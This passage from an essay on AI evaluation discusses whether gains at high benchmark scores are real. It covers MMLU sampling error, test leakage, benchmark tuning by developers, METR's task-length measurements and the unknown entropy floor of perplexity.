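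Lee suggests that the differences among recent MMLU scores, which all lie between 88% and 93%, could be random noise, but sampling error is too small to explain them. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the standard error at a score of 90% is a quarter of a point, and the 1.5-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is about four standard errors of the difference. The noise would have to come from something else, such as the wording of the prompt or the way the tester reads the answers.

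More questions don't help if they have leaked into the training text, because the model can memorize the answers. If it memorizes a random fifth of a test, it avoids a fifth of the failures it would otherwise have had. That adds ten points to a model that would otherwise score 50%, but only 0.4 points to one that would score 98%. When progress is measured by the proportional drop in failures, leaks therefore distort the result as much at 98% as at 50%. METR keeps most of its tasks private to guard against leaks.

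Developers can also tune for a benchmark without seeing its questions, by training on similar ones or by trying prompts until the score rises. The model may get better at that kind of question, but the gain is weaker evidence of improvement at anything else. METR guards against this in its own evaluations by adjusting the software around a model on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another.

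### Checking whether a gain is real

A gain that comes from matching wrong answers in the answer key should shrink when someone corrects the key, and a gain that comes from leaked questions should disappear on new questions. ImageNet's late gains persisted on a new set of photographs, though correcting the labels reduced some of them. Questions in the running-total task can't leak, because a program generates new lists for every test.

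Longer tasks widen the gaps between high scores. Distinguishing 99% accuracy per step from 99.5% at two standard errors takes about 2,400 single steps from each model. In chains of 100 steps, those accuracies give success rates of 37% and 61%, so about 33 chains from each model are enough. Each model then takes more steps, about 3,300, but the tester has only 33 results per model to check. Chains also show whether a model repairs its mistakes or repeats them, which single steps can't show.

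However, they cost more to build. Lee estimates that timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000. Very high reliability is hard to measure even on short tasks. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Estimates near the top also depend on the statistical method. METR (2026) corrected a modeling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

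### The same problem with perplexity

For loss, the equivalent of a perfect score is the entropy floor, which is unknown. A drop from 0.80 to 0.76, the latest level on OpenAI's chart, could therefore be a small or large gain, depending on where the floor is.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss before | Reducible loss after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 10% |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 20% |
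| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 80% |

The floor of the loss is harder to find than the ceiling of a benchmark. Reviewers can count the bad questions in MMLU, but they can't tell from reading a file of code how predictable each token was, because that depends on what else the programmer might have written. Researchers can estimate the floor by fitting a curve to the losses of many models, but the estimate depends on the shape they assume for the curve far beyond the data.

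Measurements of loss can have the same problems as benchmark scores. OpenAI's sample was small and contained only code, so its result could reflect sampling error or tuning. Loss can also mislead if the test text appeared in training, just as a benchmark score can if the questions leaked. As with benchmarks, the natural way to check is to test on new text and a wider range of subjects.

The compounding argument applies to errors that make a program fail, and the loss doesn't measure those separately. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a typical probability of 47% per token, so the chance of reproducing one particular 100-token program is 0.47 to the power of 100, which is practically zero. Models still write correct programs much longer than that, because many other programs would work just as well. The loss also includes harmless choices, such as the name of a variable, so a fall of 0.04 could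 halve the rate of breaking errors or leave it unchanged.

Developers also measure loss on text that people wrote. The model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, which is much like the error-free histories that Sinha and colleagues supplied. Perplexity can't measure whether a model makes more mistakes after its own earlier ones, so two models with equal loss could differ greatly in how well they recover from errors on a long task.
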